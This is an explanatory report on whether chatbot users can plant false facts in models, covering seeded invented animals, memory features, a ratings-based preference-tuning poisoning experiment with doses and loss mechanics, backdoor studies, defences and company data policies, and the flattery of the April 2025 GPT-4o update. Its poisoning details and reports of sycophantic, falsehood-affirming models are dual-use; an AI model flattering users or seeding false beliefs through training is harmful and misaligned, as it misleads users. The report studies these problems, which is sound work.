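A single sentence of warning can change the results a great deal. In the experiment with the 300 patient cases, Omar and colleagues repeated the questions with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* describes it as a one-sentence reminder that the information might be inaccurate. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5. These are the shares of answers that took up the invented detail:

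| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 accepted the invented detail more often than its predecessor without a warning, and far less often with one. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 could usually tell something was wrong but treated the case as given until the prompt invited doubt. If so, most of the 65% reflects the model going along with the case despite its doubts. The warning may also have made the model suspicious of anything unfamiliar, including real tests that few doctors order. A tester could check this by adding rare but genuine tests to the cases and seeing whether the model starts to reject those too.

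So a teaching experiment should include a warning only if the tester uses it both before and after seeding. Otherwise the effect of changing the prompt will look like a change in the model.

Whether a stronger model helps depends on the task. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, where the prompt told models to look for errors, those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the small model Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. Some small models did well, however, and HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* quotes the researchers' view that safety depends less on scale than on "fact-grounding and context-aware guardrails". One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to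 answer almost everything.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in the patient cases, where nobody had asked the model to look for errors. Both models are old now, so neither figure shows how current models behave.

### Repeating the claim

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how seven models, all now old, respond when a user keeps repeating a false statement. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and put each one to a model 50 times within a single conversation. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the false statement in 0.08% of its 5,000 replies, while GPT-3.5 did so in 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements the first time, but by the fiftieth repetition it was affirming 18.

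Some models "oscillated unpredictably" between accepting and rejecting the same statement (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). A tester who asks only once, after a long argument, may get either answer. When the researchers argued with increasing force instead of repeating themselves, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its replies, but it was often sarcastic, and the people who labelled its replies disagreed about what they meant.

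These rates would probably be higher for wags, because a model's training data contains nothing that contradicts a claim about what an invented animal eats, whereas it contains many statements that a square has four sides. In the university's account in *Study*, Kelley notes that all seven models gave way more easily on obscure topics.

Repetition didn't appear to have a lasting effect. The researchers took false answers that the models had given and presented them again in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every one. This result is weaker than it sounds because there were few errors to correct, and the number varied by model.

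Removing such a claim from the context gives more direct evidence that it is held there. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that arrange meetings through shared message boards. Some of the agents repeatedly made the false claim that one participant would be travelling all week. The researchers collected 220 cases in which another agent had accepted this claim. When they asked that agent again with the same messages in its context, it gave the false answer 58% of the time. They then used a second model to identify the messages the answer depended on, and deleted them. False answers fell to 2%, and correct answers rose from 18% to 80%.

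Deleting only the most important message still left 50% of answers false, because the other copies of the claim remained. Deleting the same number of messages at random left 41% false. The agents' weights stayed the same throughout.

In all 220 cases, the agent had already accepted the lie, yet when given an identical conversation it repeated the false answer only 58% of the time. Even when a claim is in the context, a model doesn't give the same answer on every attempt.

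### What a chatbot remembers between chats

Memory features carry information from one conversation to the next, which makes it harder for most users to see the difference between a model reading a fact and learning it. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT saved memories in 2024, and in 2025 it extended the feature to draw on a user's earlier chats as well.

A saved memory is a short note, usually about the user. The software may store one when the user asks it to remember something, or when the model picks out a detail that looks useful for later. After a conversation about wags, the note might read, "User is interested in wags, African animals that like apples." The software then copies the note into later chats, normally out of the user's sight. Drawing on earlier chats works similarly, except that the software supplies a summary of them or passages from them.

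To the user, this looks like learning, especially if the chatbot promised to remember, but the memory applies only to that account. Deleting the original conversation may not remove the fact, since OpenAI told users when it launched the feature that deleting a chat does not erase the memories made from it. Someone who deletes the chat, asks again and still hears about apples may understandably think the model has learned the fact for everyone, when it is only saved in a note on their account.

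### Fresh chat, memory off, another account

A user can find out which it is in a few minutes. As in a baseline test, web search should be off and the question should contain none of the seeded facts, as in "What do wags eat?"

The user first asks in a new chat on the same account. If the model no longer mentions the apples, it was getting them from the old conversation. If it still mentions them, the user switches memory off, including any separate setting for past chats, and opens another new chat. The user also needs to remove custom instructions and uploaded files, because the software can add them to a conversation in the same way. A "temporary" chat can replace switching memory off only if the app also keeps existing memories out of it.

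Switching memory back on makes the check stronger. An answer that disappears with memory off and returns with memory on almost certainly came from the stored notes, by the same reasoning as in the experiment with the deleted messages. Because answers vary so much, the user should ask several times in each condition.

The last step is to have somebody else ask the same question, in the same words and with the same version of the model, from an account that has never mentioned wags. This catches anything the first user forgot to switch off. If the second account also gets the answer "apples", that may still be a lucky guess, so it helps to ask about the dancing in the rain too. If a stranger's chatbot mentions the dancing on the same afternoon the first user typed it in, a leak in the test is a more likely explanation than a training update, because an update requires the company to collect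 the conversation, train on it and release the result.

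## Training on users' ratings: controlled experiments

If a company uses chat ratings for preference tuning, a user's rating may later change a model's weights. In the paper that introduced the wag, released in July 2025 and revised in 2026, Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research studied whether this process could teach a model false facts, but not whether companies train on users' ratings. They acted first as the user, rating answers about an invented entity, and then as the company, training a model on those ratings.

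Hillel and colleagues simulate an ordinary account holder, who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data directly. Earlier work usually assumed an attacker with more control. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on preference tuning, includes a task in which the attacker tries to get chosen content into a model's answers. Hillel and colleagues point out that such attacks typically rely on someone who controls both the prompt and the answer.

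### Rewarding a sentence the model has to produce first

A user can only reward an answer that the model gives, and a model that has not been trained on any text about the invented wag is unlikely to say unprompted that wags live in the African jungle. The simulated user therefore puts two statements in the prompt, the seeded fact and an ordinary answer about the same name, and asks the model to pick one at random. The user gives a thumbs-up if the model produces the seeded fact and a thumbs-down if it produces the ordinary answer. In a second version, the prompt also includes the plain question whose answer the researchers hope to influence, "What is a wag?"

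The model should produce the seeded fact roughly half the time before training. If it almost never did, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, a reward could hardly make the sentence more likely. In a 2026 workshop poster, Hillel and colleagues report that GPT-5 produced the seeded fact 43% of the time, Zephyr-7B 68% and Qwen 2.5-7B 46.67%. The GPT-5 result shows that a much stronger model would also produce the seeded fact, but the researchers never trained GPT-5, so the result doesn't show whether the training would work on it.

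The main runs used 2,000 training examples. The tester supplied 200 about the invented entity, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot answers that represented other users' feedback. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, for a single pass through the data. The training adjusted the weights after every 33 examples, or about 60 times in total, and each adjustment used three or four of the tester's examples on average. Training took less than an hour on one chip.

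One training example confirms the doubt about the name "wag". Its ordinary answer describes Wag as a popular dog-walking app, and a dog-walking company called Wag does exist. In that example, the ratings pushed the model away from a true answer about a real company as well as towards an invented animal.

### What one rating does

The main experiments used KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a form of preference tuning that needs only one rated answer at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each rated answer, the training computes a loss, a number that falls as the model moves in the direction the rating asks for. In the form that Hillel and colleagues used, the loss is

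loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the rating: +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- r measures how much more likely the answer has become. It equals ln(p / q), where p is the probability that the model in training gives the answer after that prompt, and q is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is a frozen copy from before the training.
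- z is the baseline term, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model in general. In practice, the training estimates it by matching prompts with answers that belong to other prompts. If a sentence about wags became more likely after every prompt, z would rise too and cancel some of the gain.
- β controls how soon the loss levels off as r grows. The usual value is 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At t = 0 it equals 0.5.

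For a single thumbs-up, with β = 0.1 and z = 0, the model and the reference model are identical before training, so p / q is 1, r is 0 and the loss is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If training makes the answer e^5 (about 148) times as likely as in the reference model, r is 5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.38. For a thumbs-down the signs reverse, and the loss reaches 0.38 when the answer is 1/148 as likely as in the reference model.

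So a large change in probability reduces the loss only modestly, and training keeps changing the probability. At r = 5, the loss is still about 94% as sensitive to a further change in r as it was at the start. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the answer would have to become about 3.5 billion times as likely.

In the wag experiment, a thumbs-up can't come close to that. The model already produces the seeded sentence about half the time when it has to pick one of two, so the sentence's probability can at most double. At that limit, r is ln 2, or 0.69, and the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.48. A thumbs-down can change r much more, because the ordinary answer can become rarer without limit, so the ratings may do more to suppress the ordinary answer than to promote the wag. The tester needs the change to carry over to other prompts, especially the plain question, where the seeded sentence starts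 out very unlikely and its probability can rise much further.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if users disagree about two answers to the same prompt, a KTO update makes the answer that the majority prefers relatively more likely, provided good and bad ratings carry equal weight. Many users might oppose a tester's ratings of a false claim about the S&P 500, but nobody else is rating answers about wags, so the tester is the majority from the first rating. Using an invented entity therefore makes the attack more likely to succeed, as well as making its effect easier to isolate.

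DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, is an older method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × (r₊ − r₋)),

where r₊ belongs to the answer the user preferred and r₋ to the one the user rejected. At the start the two are equal and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Only the difference matters, so the model can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred one stays where it was. A chatbot user who rates one answer doesn't supply a pair. The experimenters could easily make pairs, because every prompt about wags came with both statements.

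### Forced-choice and open questions give different answers

After training, Hillel and colleagues questioned the new model without the rated conversations in its context. It had no web retrieval or stored notes, so any change in its answers beyond random variation had to come from the weights. Most tests on live chatbots leave the source of such a change uncertain. This setup removes that uncertainty, but it doesn't show what the model had learned.

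The researchers asked both forced-choice and open questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer to an open question contained the false claim. The researchers reviewed most of its verdicts in a set of trial runs and used the errors they found to improve its instructions. They report that they agreed with all of its verdicts in the final check.

They also ran a comparison in which the simulated user had more power than any real one. Here the experimenters wrote the false answers themselves, attached them to the plain question and marked them as liked. These are the shares of answers that favoured the seeded claim about an invented entity:

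| Training | Forced-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | – |
| Ratings of the model's own answers, 200 of 2,000 examples | 51% | no effect at ordinary doses |
| The same, with the plain question added to the prompt | 65% | no effect at ordinary doses |
| Ratings of the model's own answers, 5,000 of 10,000 examples | – | 16% |
| False answers written by the experimenters | 97% | 93% |

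In the last row, the model names the wag's habitat in 93% of its answers to an open question. Preference tuning can therefore put a new claim into a model's weights as well as change its tone, at least when the training examples have the same form as the later question.

An ordinary user can't arrange that, and the middle rows show the results without it. These questions have two options, so a model with no view would choose the seeded claim half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% could mean that the ratings removed the model's preference for the ordinary answer without creating a preference for the seeded claim, as one might expect if the thumbs-down ratings caused most of the change. The 65% is above chance, though not by much.

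The forced-choice score can also rise while the open answers stay the same because a forced-choice question compares the probabilities of only two sentences, while in an open answer the seeded sentence competes with everything else the model might write. Suppose that, after the plain question, the model gives the seeded sentence a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the ordinary sentence 1 in 10,000. Training then makes the seeded sentence 148 times as likely and leaves the ordinary sentence's probability unchanged. The forced-choice question would now favor the seeded sentence by about 15 to 1, but the model would produce it in an open answer only about once in 700 attempts.

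The form of the question probably matters too. Training shows the model two statements about wags and rewards it for producing one of them. A forced-choice question also presents two statements about wags, while an open question does not. The model might therefore have learned which of two such statements to pick without learning to mention the animal unprompted. Some statements may even have appeared in both training and evaluation, because the files described in the appendix include a set of invented facts marked for use in both.

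A control entity could help separate these possibilities. If the trained model also came to prefer claims about another invented animal that nobody had rated, it would have learned to accept odd statements in general rather than the specific claims about the wag.

The 16% on open questions is harder to dismiss, because those questions give the model no options to choose from. The workshop poster gives 11% for what appears to be the same result. Either figure would be a small but real effect, and a company with a hundred million users might not want even one answer in a hundred to describe an animal that one user made up. But reaching it took a training set in which half of all examples came from the attacker, and someone who rates answers through an ordinary account is unlikely to supply half of a company's feedback.

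The runs with open questions also used a different learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and a different number of passes through the data, so the columns of the table differ in more than the type of question. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting. They recommend starting at 0.000005, including when training only a small add-on to the model, as was done here. Hillel and colleagues list a rate of 0.0001 for Zephyr, which is 20 times as high. A company that used a lower rate might see a weaker effect from the same 200 examples, or need more examples to get the same effect.

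### Real news, DPO and general ability

The same method reached a higher final rate with false financial news than with invented entities. The share of forced-choice answers that favoured the false headline rose from 34% to 80.7% in the paper, or to 86.7% on the poster. The gain was smaller, at about 47 percentage points against 60 for invented entities, because the model already chose many of the false headlines before training. On open questions, the poster reports a rate of 8% for the news, even with a large amount of training data. The gap between choosing a false claim from a set of options and producing it in an open answer therefore also appears with familiar subjects.

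The effect was much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report success rates of 11% and 5%, but describe the method's results as comparable to KTO's. In the abstract of the version presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they say the effects persist under both methods. The figures support the narrower conclusion that DPO may transmit a little of the seeded claim under these conditions. They don't establish that DPO is safer. A fair comparison would need settings suited to each method, since the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues.

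The training didn't obviously damage the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used test of knowledge across school and university subjects, Zephyr scored 63.2% before the training with experimenter-written answers and 62.9% after. A company that relied on such a test to approve an update wouldn't notice that the model now treated wags as real, because none of the questions mention them.

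### Does the number of bad ratings matter, or their share?

Hillel and colleagues lean towards the view that the effect depends on the number of bad examples rather than the attacker's share of the data. They write in their poster that it "scales with absolute volume of malicious feedback", and in their paper they describe the attack as still effective among ordinary ratings "orders of magnitude larger" in number. If they are right, a few hundred bad examples could be enough however large the company's dataset is. If the share mattered instead, a single user would have little influence, because a company collects far more ratings than any one person can give.

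The two versions of the paper give conflicting figures for this. The first reports a 73% success rate with 1,000 poisoned examples (ones the attacker supplied) among 10,000 clean ones, a ratio of 1 to 10, or about 9% of the total. The revision gives the same success rate but a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean either 100 poisoned examples or 100,000 clean ones if the other number stayed the same. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the revision. At 1 to 10, the clean data are only one order of magnitude larger, so the phrase "orders of magnitude" overstates the difference.

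Even the correct ratio wouldn't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. In the main runs, 200 of 2,000 examples (10%) were poisoned. Using 1,000 among 10,000 multiplies the number by five and leaves the share almost unchanged. If the questions were comparable, success rose from 65% to 73%, which is small enough to fit either explanation. The open-question result doesn't separate them either, because the run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned raised both the number and the share. A more useful experiment would keep the same 200 poisoned examples and add 2,000, 20,000 and then 200,000 ordinary ones.

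Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with a different kind of training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its context. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and mixed in documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents did not work, but 250 were enough in all the models, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

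They found the same pattern when they finetuned finished models. With Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether a backdoor took hold. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more. Hillel and colleagues cite this evidence to support their view, and it is much stronger than their own evidence. But the models in these experiments learned by imitating complete poisoned texts, not from ratings. The attacker wrote the answers, as in the wag experiment's most successful condition.

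The name of an invented entity resembles a trigger in that it hardly appears in ordinary data, so those data contain nothing that would teach the model otherwise. The result could therefore plausibly carry over to wags, but this is a guess until somebody tests it with ratings.

### When clean data tie a claim to its prompt

Adding clean data can also make a model learn a behaviour that it doesn't learn without that data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model Qwen3-8B had written under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and each answered a prompt from a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72%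 of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't.

So the same poisoned examples had no effect on their own but a large effect when mixed with other data. When the researchers instead fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned, and disappeared when all of it was poisoned. Knowing only the number of poisoned examples, or only their share of the data, would not have been enough to predict both results.

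The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In a test with old-fashioned names for birds, the small model Gemma-3-4b-it responded to Michael like somebody from the 19th century in 77.3% of answers after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so in 7.7% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. Let the strength of a trait be the sum of a weight for the task, a, and a weight for the trigger, b. The task and the trigger occur together in every poisoned example, so fitting these examples only requires a + b to equal 1. Many combinations satisfy this, and training may put most of the weight on the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and don't show the trait, so they push a towards 0. Then b has to be close to 1, and the trait appears when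 the trigger does.

The wag ratings have a similar structure. Each of the tester's prompts in the second version combines a question about wags with an instruction to choose between two statements. If the model learns to link the ratings to the instruction, it will favour the wag when it sees a similar choice and otherwise answer as before, which is roughly the pattern in the results. This explanation is an inference from a different kind of training, since Clarke and colleagues used no ratings.

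UltraFeedback contains general conversations, whereas Clarke and colleagues found the strongest effect when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. If other users asked what a wag is without the tester's special prompt and liked the chatbot's normal answer, their ratings would supply closely matched clean examples. These should tie the seeded fact more tightly to the special prompt and make it less likely to appear for anyone else. On the other hand, ratings of random choices about unrelated subjects might weaken the link to the instruction and strengthen the link to wags. Both kinds of ratings would be worth using to test the poster's claim that ordinary preference data helped the learned behaviour generalise.

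### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. In the first version, they tested two factual prompts, four headlines and one insecure code task, all on one model, and they caution that the particular content may have influenced the results. In the revision, they added DPO and cross-checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are a weak guide to whether the method would work better or worse on a current chatbot. Larger models might learn a claim from fewer examples, but they might also be better at keeping a game of chance separate from a statement about animals.

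Models may also refuse to repeat planted text. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a related attempt to have such text reinforced during training, which failed because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused.

The experimenters also simulated the ratings, building records of prompts, answers and labels and training on all of them. A company, however, might discard feedback from an account that rates hundreds of answers about the same unknown animal, or remove prompts that dictate both possible answers. Hillel and colleagues reply that companies disclose too little for outsiders to know whether they do this. They accept that private filters may already stop the attack, say that they aim to draw attention to the weakness, and report that they contacted the major providers.

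They also reply to the objection that feedback given in an odd context should affect only that context. They argue that this idea is reassuring but wrong, because in the experiments the rewarded behaviour spread beyond the prompts that produced it. That is correct for forced-choice questions. For open questions about invented entities, however, the objection holds up rather well at ordinary doses. The abstract's claim of "durable knowledge-level updates" fits the answers written by experimenters far better than the ones an ordinary user could elicit.

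Companies keep training their models, so it is unclear how durable a false fact learned from ratings would be. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually weakened. A false fact about an invented entity such as the wag might likewise survive one update but fade in the next, particularly if no new ratings supported it.

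As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of the wag experiment, although the models are free to download and the main run takes less than an hour. A replication with a dozen random names, half of them kept as control entities, would show whether the results depend on "wag" and "Drizzle".

### Defences

Work on defences has made more progress, though mostly against other attacks. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who reverses some of the labels in a DPO dataset, so that the rejected answer counts as the preferred one. They analyse a simplified model in which each answer is represented by a list of numerical features. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, and β is a constant in DPO, reversing the label changes that pair's contribution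 to the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the model's current parameters.

A defender can therefore calculate, before any training, how much damage each pair could do if somebody had reversed it. One version of the defence removes the K pairs that could do the most damage, and a gentler version keeps them but gives them less weight. The defender needs an upper limit on the number of reversed labels but doesn't have to identify them. Removing pairs also discards honest ratings. To defend against 200 bad examples in 2,000, the defender would have to remove a tenth of the data.

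Yang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, including UltraFeedback, which supplied the ordinary ratings in the wag experiment. Most of their results concern the simplified models, and the attack they guard against reverses existing labels, whereas the wag's tester adds new prompts and rates the answers. Two short sentences about an animal may differ too little in their features to rank among the most dangerous pairs, and the filter would then leave them in.

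The results with diluted data expose a weakness in another precaution, training a test model on the suspicious ratings alone to see whether it learns anything from them. Clarke and colleagues' first 5,000 lists would have passed that check. A company would have to train the test model on the suspicious ratings together with the rest of its data, then question it both with and without the kind of prompt that the ratings came from.

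## Whether companies train on public chats and ratings

Outsiders know much less about how real companies use chats and ratings than about the simulated company in the wag experiment. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all reserve the right to train on some user conversations, but none publishes what happens to any particular chat.

### What each company may use

These are the terms in late 2026, as set out on the help page where OpenAI explains its use of chats, in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and on the page where Meta describes its training data:

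| Company | Chats it may train on | How a user opts out | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | No training by default |
| Google | Gemini, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" or use a temporary chat | Work and school accounts may have other terms |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Turn off "Help improve our AI models" or use an incognito chat | Separate commercial terms |
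| Meta | Conversations with its AI features | File an objection, where Meta accepts one | No separate rule given |

Most people never change a default, so defaults largely determine how much data a company gets. OpenAI confirms in *What if I want to keep my history on* that sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that opting out protects only new conversations. Google said in March 2025 that its activity setting, as it then worked, was on by default for adults.

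Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic could train on chats only if it had flagged them for a safety review, the user had reported them or the user had opted in. On 28 August 2025, it published *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days.

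Anthropic presents this as a choice for users. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting. The difference matters most for people who accept the terms without reading them. Later revisions have kept the choice. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeats it for the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, and the change that the tracking site ConductAtlas describes in the 10 September version concerns residents of Korea.

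Meta also trains on public posts. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would begin using Europeans' posts on 27 May 2025 unless they opted out. It would also train on conversations with its chatbot, but not on private WhatsApp conversations, according to the same report. In a copy of its objection form, Meta warns that it may still use information about a person that appears in somebody else's post, even if that person objects. Americans may have no general opt-out. BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?* listed none for them in June 2026, but this third-party summary is weaker evidence than Meta's own terms would be.

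Business terms matter to testers because many researchers reach models through an API, which lets software send questions directly. OpenAI says it doesn't train on anything sent through its API by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change doesn't apply to its API. If a tester sends a thousand automated messages about wags through OpenAI's API without opting in to sharing, and the model later fails to describe the wag, the tester learns nothing about whether the public can teach the model.

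### Ratings have their own rules

Rating a response can let a company train on a conversation that the user's settings would otherwise exclude. OpenAI says it may train on the entire conversation attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Google doesn't train on new chats while "Keep activity" is off unless the user sends feedback, in which case it also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists feedback as a ground for using a conversation, separate from the user's general permission.

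Opting out is therefore not enough to keep a baseline test private. A tester who gives a thumbs-down to a confabulated description of the wag may be sending the company the whole conversation, including any questions about control entities.

OpenAI's descriptions differ slightly. Its chart of privacy measures lists feedback from users "whose data control settings allow model improvements" (OpenAI, 2025), which is narrower than the rule on its help page. Meta is vaguer. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's privacy policy now covers the feedback people give to its AI, but Meta could collect that feedback without training on it.

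### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest evidence that a released model was trained on ratings comes from an update that OpenAI withdrew. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

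OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A reward signal is a score that determines which answers training makes more likely. OpenAI believes that the added signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

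Users' ratings helped train a model in a product that 500 million people used each week, and OpenAI thinks they helped shift the model's general behaviour. The size of their effect is less certain, because the same update included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment".

The case doesn't show that any single user's fact got into the model. In the training OpenAI describes, the model writes new answers to prompts, and reward signals score them. The ratings influence the scores, but the model may never train on the text of the rated conversations. Almost any prompt gives a model a chance to flatter, and many people's ratings can reward flattery at once. But to learn that wags dance in the rain, the model would have to receive a training prompt that brings up wags and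 write that they dance in the rain, and a handful of ratings would have to raise that answer's score. Hillel and colleagues avoided these obstacles by training directly on rated answers about the wag.

If a company used ten million ratings and a tester supplied 200 of them, the tester's share would be 0.002%, compared with 10% in the main wag experiment. The experiment didn't show whether the share of bad ratings matters or only their number.

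OpenAI's checks before the launch failed to stop the flattery, and would probably have missed a false claim about wags too. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no evaluation for flattery and released the update.

### From one message to a changed model

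Suppose a user with default settings types that wags like apples. The message may pass through most of these steps, though not necessarily in this order, before it can affect a released model:

| Step | What companies disclose | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which accounts and chats are eligible | Which eligible chats they pick, and how many |
| Removal of personal data | They separate chats from accounts and filter some details | What happens to an invented name |
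| Filtering | They remove some harmful or low-quality material | Whether anyone checks users' factual claims |
| Deduplication | They remove repeated text | How similar two chats must be to count as repeats |
| Mixing | User data is one source among several | Its share, and how often training repeats it |
| Release | OpenAI described its tests in 2025 | How long a chat takes to reach a released model |

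Even a conversation selected for review could work against the tester. Human reviewers at Google read a subset of chats, mark inaccurate or harmful answers, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who received the wag conversation might search for the animal, find nothing and write that it doesn't exist. The conversation would then have contributed to training by teaching the model the opposite of the seeded fact.

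Filtering out personal data may affect an invented person differently from an invented animal. OpenAI has built a tool called Privacy Filter that masks personal information in training data, and says the tool can tell a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. It could mistake an invented scientist whom no public source mentions for a private individual, but it would probably not mask text about an invented animal such as the wag.

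Another privacy technique could block a lone tester altogether. In Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, the company says that before it trains on chats personalised with data from a user's other apps, it either takes steps to reduce personal information or applies techniques such as differential privacy. In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that for any possible result of training,

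P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

where ε is a number the developer chooses, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Let the result be a model that describes the wag's dancing. If that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening without the tester's data and ε were 1, the tester could raise the chance to no more than 2.7 in a million. Google gives no value for ε there, and the rule covers only these personalised chats. A group of testers would also have more influence than one, because the basic guarantee concerns one person's data at a time.

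Published descriptions of filtering mostly concern web pages. OpenAI says it filters the public internet content it gathers to remove hate speech, spam and sites that collect personal information, but doesn't say whether it filters chats the same way. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* touches on all 12 required categories. OpenAI lists users among its sources in the summary, but says only that it processes its datasets with "a variety of techniques".

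OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all describe removing duplicates, so a company might reduce a tester's 200 identical messages about wags to one. The wag experiment, by contrast, counted all 200 of its examples.

Once a chat is in the training data, it can stay there for a long time. Anthropic says it may use the same material at several stages of training and again for newer models, so a seeded fact that has no visible effect on one release could appear in a later one. Anthropic also explains in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that switching training off doesn't remove a user's data from finished models or from training that has already started. Deleting a chat may also come too late. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, the company removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them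 from the account for use in training.

A tester also has to allow for the time between updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, or one every two to three months. A tester who seeds a fact and asks about it four days later will most likely be querying the same weights.

### Products that update within hours

Some coding tools change much faster. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company said it trained Tab on whether people accepted its suggestions and released new versions several times a day. It needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

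In Cursor's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

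Users' behaviour quickly changed Tab's weights. But these results concern when the model should make a suggestion, and they come from a very large number of users, so they don't show that one programmer could teach Tab a made-up function name that it would then suggest to a stranger. An invented programming library would be a good way to test this, provided the stranger's project didn't contain the function's name.

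### Tay

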